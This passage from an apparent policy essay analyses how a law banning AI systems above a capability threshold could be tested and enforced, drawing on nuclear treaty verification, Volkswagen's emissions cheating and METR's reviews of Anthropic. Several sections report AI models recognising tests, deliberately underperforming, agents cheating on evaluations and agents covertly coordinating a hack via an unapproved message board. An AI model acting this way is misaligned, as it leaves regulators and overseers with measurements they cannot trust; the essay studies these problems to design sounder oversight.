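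The negotiators had foreseen part of the problem. Weapon designers cannot predict the force of a new device exactly, so the negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for talks about them. They also agreed that the two sides would exchange geological data and the measured force of some past tests, so that each could correct its scale. This data might have ended the argument, but the exchange would happen only when the treaty came into force, and the Reagan administration would not bring it into force until it could verify compliance.

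In August and September 1988, each country measured one test at the other's site, using a cable buried near the bomb that recorded the shock wave directly. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for any test with a planned force above 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect that December.

An AI regulator will face the same two kinds of error. Testing on more projects reduces random error but not bias, which comes from the conditions of the test, such as a scaffold that suits one company's model better than another's. The equivalent of the 1988 experiment would be for the regulator to run a few reference models with known scores through each developer's test setup and check whether the results match. The statute should require this from the day it takes effect, before anyone is accused of a violation. The treaty also shows why a wide guard band is hard to get accepted. On the evidence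 it had in 1980, the United States could have ruled out violations only if the Soviet Union had stopped at about 75 kilotons. Neither country would have accepted that, since both wanted to test weapons up to the treaty's limit, and AI companies will resist a wide band because they will want to build models up to the threshold.

### Earlier lines

A drafter can accept that nobody will observe a system crossing the threshold, and impose duties at lower levels of capability. The British draft on superintelligence does this with four precursor skills, and tries to cover improvements in those skills as well as the level reached. ControlAI defines an improvement in a skill as "material" if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. This avoids a fixed number that developers could stop just below.

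The draft does not solve the problem of small steps, because it does not specify which earlier system the expert should compare the new one with. If each monthly update counts separately, an expert could honestly find none of ten updates meaningful, even though together they took a system from breaking into badly protected websites to breaking into banks. Comparing the new system with the developer's best system on a fixed date would close this gap, as would adding up all improvements over twelve months.

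The definition is also limited to section 13, which sets out the precautions developers must take. The far more serious offence in section 7, which carries up to life imprisonment, covers activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a skill "within the meaning of section 5", but section 5 does not define "material". A court would probably apply the section 13 definition, but nobody should face a life sentence when the meaning of a key term is uncertain.

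The draft has a second safeguard that relies less on exact measurement. The minister can issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believe that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the developer has broken no rule. The direction can stop an activity or restrict the use of a system for up to six months, and the minister can renew it only after reviewing it and explaining the reasons to Parliament. They must also consider whether a less restrictive measure would do. When a capability nears the threshold gradually, this is a better tool than prosecution, because a temporary pause on uncertain evidence does much less harm than a wrongful conviction.

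The sample clause could use the same idea:

> If a system completes between 107 and 119 projects, its developer may not release a more capable version until the regulator has tested the system again on at least 1,000 new projects.

The small test then works as a filter. A system that can really do 45% of the work has a good chance of triggering the second test, but only about a 6% chance of failing it.

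### Tests at fixed intervals of progress

A guard band that allows only for measurement error assumes that the developer tests often enough. If a system can gain 56 projects in one release, as Fable did, the regulator also needs room for the next jump. Subtracting 13 for error and 56 for growth from the limit of 120 leaves a threshold of 51. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra, at about 50 projects, would have been just under that threshold and Fable 5.2 far over it, so such a rule would in effect regulate every leading developer.

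Testing during training makes the jumps between tests smaller, so the band can be narrower. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which means training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Testing at fixed time intervals is simpler, but each interval covers more progress when progress speeds up. Spacing tests by measured ability seems most direct, but equal steps on a scale need not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that required a test at every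 tenfold increase would allow very different amounts of progress between tests.

For the sample clause, it would be reasonable to test at every doubling of effective compute and at least every three months. A developer would then get several results on the way from 43 to 99 and could use each one to predict the next.

### Limits on the speed of growth

The draft SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits address gradual increases directly, without requiring anyone to decide where danger begins. However, according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the late-2026 pace of capability growth.

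An advantage of measuring growth is that if a test overstates every system by the same factor, the error cancels when systems are compared. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of METR's horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed a great deal. He could not test whether METR had biased the results by giving harder tasks to more skilled people.

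That stability comes from a trend across many models over several years. A law would have to judge one company over a short period, which is much harder. Suppose the clause let a developer raise its score by no more than 12 projects a year, or 5 percentage points on a 240-project test, so that going from 99 to 120 would take 21 months. With 240 new projects each year, the measured change between two tests would have a standard error of about 11 projects, and a developer that had made no progress would appear to break the limit about one time in seven. With 1,000 new projects a year and the same 5-point limit, false alarms would fall to about one in eighty. Reusing the same projects would also reduce the error, but developers would get better at those projects.

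A growth limit would also restrict the wrong companies unless it started at some minimum level. A small developer that went from 10 projects to 60 in a year would break the limit while remaining far behind everyone else. Starting the limit at 80 projects would fix this. A growth limit only delays when developers cross the threshold, so it is worth having only if legislators will use the extra time.

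### Judging whether Anthropic had doubled its pace

Anthropic has set a limit of roughly this kind for itself, though crossing it triggers the company's own safety rules rather than a legal penalty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions in the July 2026 version of those rules. First, the company must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

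Anthropic's earlier statements show how much the description of a result near a limit depends on who gives it. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already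 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had objected to Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk from automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside inspector's decision on whether a company has crossed a growth limit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training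 compute, headcount and AI use. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
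| Same data, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The choice of models affects the estimate as much as the statistics do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's recent internal models. A regulator who saw only the models on sale would have concluded that the company was further below the limit. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

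The condition about causes is harder still. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic would then be below a limit of two if a law counted only the part due to AI, but it may be over the limit under its own policy, which requires only that automation is a plausible explanation. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic is over the limit in its policy.

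A clause that referred to the speed of AI research would give a different number. Cotra reasons that progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If only methods have sped up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. On a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in methods, so between four and nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. The same company in the same month could therefore be at 1.9 or at 12, depending on whether the law refers to what the models can do or to what the researchers get done, so a clause that says "doubles the pace of AI research" needs to specify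 which it means.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists further weaknesses. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the link to ordinary work is uncertain. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

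The largest weakness is legal, because neither a reader nor a judge could check the figure of two. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a fair concern, and METR listed what it could not discuss. But if breaking a growth limit is to carry a penalty, the regulator needs a legal right to the unredacted data, and the accused company needs to be able to contest how the regulator uses it.

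## Testing when the developer gains from a low score

A guard band allows for chance errors in a score. It gives much less protection if the developer, or the system itself, pushes the score down. AI developers have so far wanted high scores because they help to sell models. But under the sample clause, Anthropic's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index would leave the company 21 projects short of committing a crime, and its testers would have good reason to stop looking for better results.

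### How a score can mislead

A score is too high if the developer trained the model on the test questions, either on purpose or by collecting text that happened to contain them. Under a ban, a developer would take care to avoid this. The regulator would still need to keep the test projects secret, because a developer that had them could train its system to fail only those.

AI agents also raise their scores by cheating. In early 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models of four companies, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". At present outside testers look for cheating to stop developers from overstating what their systems can do. Under a ban, a developer whose system had scored 121 would look for cheating itself, because disqualifying two projects would make the system lawful.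 It would have no reason to point out projects that its system should have passed, so the regulator needs a full record of every run, including the failures.

The easiest way to get a low score is weak elicitation. Testers who choose a cheap setting and try only one set of instructions can truthfully say that they followed the procedure. But no test can bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found it plausible that the same model could reliably do many hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At that price, 1,000 attempts at each of the 240 projects could cost $36 million. A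 law has to specify how much effort is enough, because otherwise the developer will decide.

The developer might also submit a different version from the one its customers use. The regulator can guard against this by taking a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the same but doesn't cover the instructions, tools and settings, so the developer would also have to keep a record of those.

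### Models that recognise a test

A model can also score below its ability without its developer's help, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only on tests, it has to tell a test from ordinary use, and recent models are fairly good at that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

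Those models were answering a direct question, and a model might never consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Measurements of models' internal activity suggest that some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found written remarks about being tested in very few transcripts, and treats that count as a lower bound. A regulator who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning therefore has only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize one.

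A model recognising that it is being tested matters only if this changes the result. It did in experiments summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), but the size and direction of the change varied between models, and most of the experiments concerned safe behaviour, not skill. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is generally sceptical of claims that AI systems scheme, describes the experiment closest to a capability ban. Researchers gave a model a goal in mathematics research and told it that nobody would deploy it if more than half of its answers were correct. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

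Under the sample clause, nobody would have to give a model that instruction, because newspapers and websites would report the law and developers would train later models on those reports. *A Model Organism* also cites a 2026 finding that what a model learns about tests during training may change its behaviour even when it writes nothing about that knowledge.

Most of this evidence shows that models can underperform when researchers set up the conditions for it. There is much less evidence that they do so unprompted on ability tests. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Anthropic has argued that a model with bad intentions would gain little by looking weak, because people would then give it less to do. METR disagreed because such a model might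 hide its abilities until a better opportunity came. A ban would strengthen METR's argument. For the systems of late 2026, though, half-hearted testing by people is probably a more common cause of low scores than deliberate underperformance by models.

Detecting deliberate underperformance is hard. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests. The other had 160 hours of staff time to find those two by studying the models' answers and internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

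However, in the same experiment, both underperforming models showed their full ability after training on one correct example of the task. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The regulator doesn't need that proof under the sample clause, which bans a capability whether or not the system hides it. The regulator could briefly train every system on worked examples and use the resulting score.

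This training has drawbacks. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from a different task did not help, so the regulator would need worked examples for each of the index's 23 categories, separate from the projects in the test. They also warn that models they had trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform strategically without being trained to. A developer could object that the regulator had built a better system than the one on sale. This objection is weak if customers can train the model themselves, but fairly good if they can't. The statute should therefore specify how much training the test includes.

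### Testing until one result comes out low

Even an honest test becomes unreliable if the developer can repeat it. Even with the guard band, which starts at 107 projects, a single test on fresh projects clears a system exactly at the legal limit about 5% of the time. If the developer can take the test five times, with new projects each time, the chance of at least one clearance is:

> 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

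The regulator could make up for this by acting at a lower score, but that quickly becomes expensive for developers of lawful systems:

| Independent tests allowed | Chance that at least one clears the system | Score at which the regulator must act to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 107 |
| 5 | 23% | 102 |
| 10 | 40% | 100 |
| 20 | 64% | 98 |

With twenty tests, the regulator would have to act against Fable 5.2, which completes about 99 projects. The problem can arise without cheating. A developer that updates its system every month and has each version tested would take twelve tests a year, giving an illegal system a 46% chance of being cleared at least once.

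Pooling the results works better. Five tests of 240 projects amount to one test of 1,200, so the regulator could act on an average score of about 114 out of 240. An illegal system at the limit would still have only a 5% chance of being cleared. A lawful system that can do 45% of the work would trigger action less than 5% of the time, compared with more than half the time for a single test. Honest developers near the threshold would therefore benefit from having every result counted. The regulator should pool all the results from one year for versions built on the same trained model, unless the developer shows that it has really removed an ability.

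The developer's private tests do no harm as long as the official test uses projects the system has never seen. If a company tries twenty versions on its own projects and submits the one with the lowest score, that score is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to new projects. But if the law accepts the company's own results as evidence, the lucky score counts, and the company has the 64% chance shown in the table. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials. From 2005, the leading journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients, so that companies could no longer quietly drop trials that had gone badly.

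### The Volkswagen diesels

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States for about six years before regulators found out that they behaved differently under test. The official emissions test ran each car on rollers in a laboratory through a set schedule of speeds. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains that these conditions were standard and public. This makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software checked signs such as distance, speed and steering wheel position, and turned on the full emissions controls if they matched a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

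The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, helped expose this while trying to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It chose models sold under the stricter American limits. Engineers at West Virginia University tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. John German of the council told the University of Michigan that he had thought a faulty car caused the high readings, while the contractors suspected their equipment and kept recalibrating it.

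The university submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but the recalled cars still polluted too much, and regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained why. Its engineers admitted the truth on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in less time. An AI regulator would need the power to stop sales as soon as it finds an unexplained gap, before proving what caused it.

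Later that September the EPA told all carmakers in a letter that it was adding checks for such software to its tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. It declined to tell them what the checks were. Regulators kept the standard test because they still needed comparable results, but a company could no longer design a car around that test alone. The European Union had been working on a road test before the scandal and made one compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, mainly to give manufacturers time to adapt and partly because road measurements are less precise.

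An AI regulator could copy the road test by opening an ordinary customer account and submitting new projects without identifying itself. Suppose a system passed 45% of 240 projects in the official test but 60% of 100 projects submitted this way. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. If a developer had pushed its score down from 125 projects passed to 119, a drop of 2.5 percentage points, the regulator would need many thousands of projects to detect it reliably. Volkswagen's cars were easy to catch because they were so far over the limit. Spot checks would therefore be good at finding gross deception but nearly useless against a company that lowers its score by a few projects.

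Spot checks also miss systems that are not on sale. The sample clause forbids building a system as well as running one, and Brinsa points out that a company can use a model internally while the public still sees only the previous generation. Inspectors need a right of access to check those systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that such access is practical, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They did so voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

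### What a developer's own evidence can establish

Regulators will want to rely on developers' own evidence, since developers know their systems best and testing is expensive. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assesses one developer's evidence in detail. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk from such automation was therefore very low. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer settle the question. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

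The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and another who thought it was zero would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

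The survey also favoured a reassuring answer. Its introduction told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees did not at first answer "unlikely". Anthropic contacted all five, and four settled on "unlikely", either because they had been thinking of a different threshold or because they had become more pessimistic about the model. The fifth was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic counted as a "no". The company did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers had implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

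Employees may also be wrong about how much AI can do. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Staff opinion can therefore overstate AI's abilities as well as understate them.

The outside evidence that persuaded METR that the risk was low came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have the second kind of evidence, because the public would not have used the system yet.

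All of this happened under a voluntary policy, with a company that invited criticism and changed its report in response. Under a criminal ban, the pressure on the survey would be much greater. The developer's evidence was still useful to the review, because outsiders could not have found the survey's flaws without the questions, follow-up details and examples of the model's mistakes that Anthropic shared. A developer's evidence can show that a system has an ability and help outsiders design a better test, but it is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, which a developer would need to show under the sample clause.

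METR's questionnaires for developers have the same limits. METR asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions that, if false, would make its GPT-5 test results misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence. It used a similar list with Anthropic in 2025 but could not publish the answers. METR said its practices in that review would not have held up against a developer trying to game them. A statute could strengthen the questionnaires by making false answers an offence.

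### Choosing the rules of the test

The regulator should choose the tester and pay for the test, out of a fee on developers if necessary. If developers choose, testers will compete for their business, and the lenient ones will get it. The terms of access also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto publication of their review and redact any part of it. It did neither, but legal tests can't depend on the developer's good behaviour.

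**Fresh projects.** Each test should use projects that no developer has seen. At the index's median price, a set of 240 would cost $48,000 or more, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Keeping each new set as difficult as the last would be harder, and the regulator would have to check this by running older systems on both sets.

The tightened clause already sets the time limit, the budget and the number of attempts. The statute should also set a standard of elicitation by requiring the tester to use the strongest settings and tools that the developer or its customers have used, after giving the system a fixed amount of training on examples. Developers will dislike this because a clever customer can raise a system's official score.

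If a company tells customers that its system does half of all freelance work and tells the regulator that it does 44%, the regulator should presume that the advertisement is true and leave the company to explain the difference. Statements to investors, such as those in Anthropic's stock market filing, are even better evidence, because a company can be liable for misleading them. But this rule would lead companies near the threshold to stop publishing scores, and researchers and customers would lose information they now get for free.

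Developers test their models constantly during training, so a duty to report every test would overwhelm the regulator. It would be enough to require reports of all complete runs on the Remote Labor Index or any similar set of paid projects, with the settings used and the individual results. A company could avoid this by testing on half a set at a time, so the duty should also cover partial runs of more than about 50 projects.

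Together, these rules might add the following to the sample clause:

> The regulator shall train each system on the official examples, then test it on projects that its developer has not seen, with the strongest settings and tools that the developer or its customers have used. Developers must report every run on more than 50 projects from this or any similar set. No person may design a system to do worse in an official test than in ordinary use.

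The last sentence is modelled on the American ban on emissions-cheating software like Volkswagen's. It would apply to a developer that trained its system to fail, but not to one whose system underperformed without anyone designing it to. The training on examples is mainly meant to address the second case.

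## Deciding which system is judged and who answers for it

The sample clause now requires the regulator to test each system with the strongest tools that its developer or customers have used. Those tools often come from other companies, and some customers combine models from several developers. If such a combination completes 120 of the 240 projects, the law has to specify which system it judges and who committed the offence: the company that trained the model, the one that wrote the software around it, or the customer who put the parts together.

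### How much a finished model can gain

Developers and their customers can improve a model a great deal after its main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. If a model with a new tool does as well as one trained with five times the compute, the tool's gain is a factor of five. Most of the changes they surveyed exceeded a factor of five, and some exceeded 20.

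| Change | Result | Worth in training compute | Extra training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates | Over 20 times | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 attempts | Beat a model 29 times its size on maths problems | Over 26 times | 0.05% | 200 times |
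| Putting GPT-3.5 in a scaffold that explores many solutions | Beat GPT-4 on programming tasks | Over 10 times | None | About 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | Roughly matched ChatGPT | About 10 times | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took these results from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains also apply only to certain tasks. For example, a calculator doesn't help with translation.

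Newer models may gain less from scaffolds, because developers now train them to use tools and to reason at length. Early in 2026, METR found that Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, did not clearly beat its own simpler ones on its time-horizon tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, though, changing the scaffold and adding a critic both seemed to affect the results.

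Combining different models can also help. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI had models from three developers build on one another's attempts at 120 visual puzzles. With up to 250 attempts at each puzzle, they found a correct answer to more than 30%, compared with 23% for repeated attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini alone. But when the system had to choose two answers to submit, its score fell below 20%, because it often failed to pick out the correct answer from those it had generated.

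### A model, a scaffold and a customer

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that passes 84 of the 240 projects (35%) with the developer's own tools. Another company builds a better scaffold, in which the model passes 115 (48%). A customer of that company then adds a second developer's model for the jobs the first model does badly, and the combination passes 132 (55%).

Only the customer has a system above 120, but the scaffold added 31 projects and the customer's change added only 17. If the customer had joined the two models first and reached 101, adding the scaffold would have crossed the limit. A rule that blames whoever made the last change would therefore assign blame by the order of the changes, regardless of how much each contributed.

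Under the clause, the first developer's official score would be at least 115 because a customer has used the scaffold. If the second model counts as a tool, the score would be 132, and the developer would be guilty because a customer had bought a rival's product. That would be a strange result, so the regulator should test a model with other people's software but without other developers' models.

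The clause also allows one attempt at each project, which is ambiguous when two models each do the job and the system submits the better result. The drafter should count only the submitted work as an attempt. The budget already limits how many drafts the system can produce, and a combination that costs more than the freelancer's fee is lawful anyway.

### Three lawful systems and a selector

Now suppose that three systems from different developers each pass 72 projects (30%). None reaches 80, the level at which the regulator may demand a test. Somebody writes a selector, a program that gives every project to all three and submits the best result. If the selector always recognises acceptable work, and each system's successes are independent of the others', the combination fails only when all three fail:

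> 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or 65.7%

That is about 158 projects. If all three systems succeed on the same 72 projects, the selector adds nothing. Real systems will fall in between, because some projects are hard for every system.

| How the successes overlap | Score with a perfect selector | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass the same projects | 30% | 72 |
| Half the projects defeat all three, and each passes 60% of the rest independently | 46.8% | 112 |
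| Successes are independent | 65.7% | 158 |
| No two systems pass the same project | 90% | 216 |

A regulator cannot work out the combined score from the three separate scores. It needs to know which projects each system passed, so developers should have to report results project by project.

The selector also has to be good. In the independent case, choosing at random among the three results would find an acceptable one on about 46% of the projects where one exists. For the combination to succeed on half of all projects, the selector must find an acceptable result on about 76% of those projects. Programs that check code by running it may manage that, but judging an animation is much harder. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge, for example, was far too lenient with newer models.

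If a customer chose between the results instead, the system would be lawful under the tightened clause, which covers only work done "without human help". An employer could then replace half its freelancers and keep one employee to pick the best of three results. ControlAI's draft bill deals with this better, because its test of independence counts a person's help only if it amounts to meaningful control. Choosing between finished videos probably doesn't give a person control over how the systems made them.

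Blame is even harder to assign here than in the first example. In the independent case, any two of the three systems would reach 51%, or 122 projects, so the combination would still be illegal if any one developer withdrew. Each developer could truthfully say that its model made no difference. A Minnesota court faced the same problem in 1920, when a railway's fire had merged with others before reaching the plaintiff's land. It held that the railway was liable if its fire had been a substantial cause of the damage, even if the other fires would have done the same damage without it. But the railway had started a fire, whereas each of these developers has only sold a lawful product.

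### Judging the model or the combination

Legislators could judge a model alone, in the best configuration its developer could foresee, or as customers actually use it. The two examples, the second of which assumes that successes are independent, show how much the score depends on this choice.

| What the law judges | Model, scaffold and second model | Three systems and a selector |
|---|---|---|
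| Each model with its developer's own tools | 84, lawful | 72 each, lawful |
| Each model with anyone's software | 115, lawful but inside the guard band | 72 or more each, probably lawful |
| Each model with anyone's software and models | 132, so the first developer is guilty | 158, so all three developers are guilty |
| The combination that somebody runs | 132, banned | 158, banned |

Judging each model alone takes few resources, and developers would know before release whether a model is lawful. But companies could sell lawful parts that customers can easily combine into a system the law was meant to prevent.

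Judging the best foreseeable configuration closes that gap, but it goes too far if it includes other developers' models, since anyone can foresee that customers will combine models. If ten models' successes were independent, they would reach 50% together when each passed only about 7% of the projects, or 16 of the 240. Real models' successes overlap much more than that, but the effective limit on each model would still be far below the one legislators had chosen.

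Judging the combination of model and software that a customer runs fits the harm best, since employers replace freelancers with whole systems. But a regulator cannot test thousands of customers' arrangements, and most customers could not afford to test their own. The sample clause therefore needs two tests. The regulator should test each model before release with the best software available. After release, it should be able to test any combination in use and act against it if it passes 120 projects.

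The regulator should test a model with as many copies as the budget allows and treat them as one system, because a developer can run as many copies as it can afford without help from anyone else. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

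### Rules for people who modify a model

Existing AI laws mostly use training compute to decide when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^26. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, additional training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. A company could therefore improve such a model substantially with 10^25 operations, about a thirtieth of the European threshold.

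The Commission sensibly wanted to spare the many small companies that adapt models from paperwork meant for the original developers. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. But if the rule were used to decide who has built a banned system, it would miss nearly everyone it needed to identify.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed compute threshold instead. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For the smallest covered models, trained with just over 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 30% of the original training compute, close to the European third. For a model trained with 10^27 operations it is 3%, which is still more than most fine-tuning would need.

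Under SB 1047, a copy fine-tuned below the threshold counted as a derivative of the original model, as did a copy combined with other software. The original developer had to guard against severe harm from derivatives, so in the first example it would have had to anticipate the scaffold. That would have given the job to a company with the money and expertise to do it, but it would also have made the company answer for strangers' work.

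The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A limit on training compute alone could have missed these smaller models. The state later amended the act.

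A rule like New York's is less necessary under the sample clause, because the regulator tests the distilled model itself. Davidson and colleagues also point out that distillation needs a better model as the teacher, so it cannot improve the most capable models. Distillation could still take a model over the limit in two ways. A system that is lawful only because it is expensive could teach a cheaper one, which might pass 120 projects within the budget. Somebody could also use the three systems and their selector as a joint teacher, to train one model that passes more than the 72 projects each system passes alone. The selector may itself be illegal, but a model trained on its output could remain in use after the selector is shut down.

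The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to publish a new report when they release a model with a "substantial modification". The Commerce Secretary could set the criteria for what counts as one, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Those criteria could take scaffolds into account, which no compute threshold does. Until the criteria exist, though, developers would have to guess whether a change qualifies, which is tolerable when a wrong guess means a late report but not when it means a crime.

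### What "easily modified" could mean

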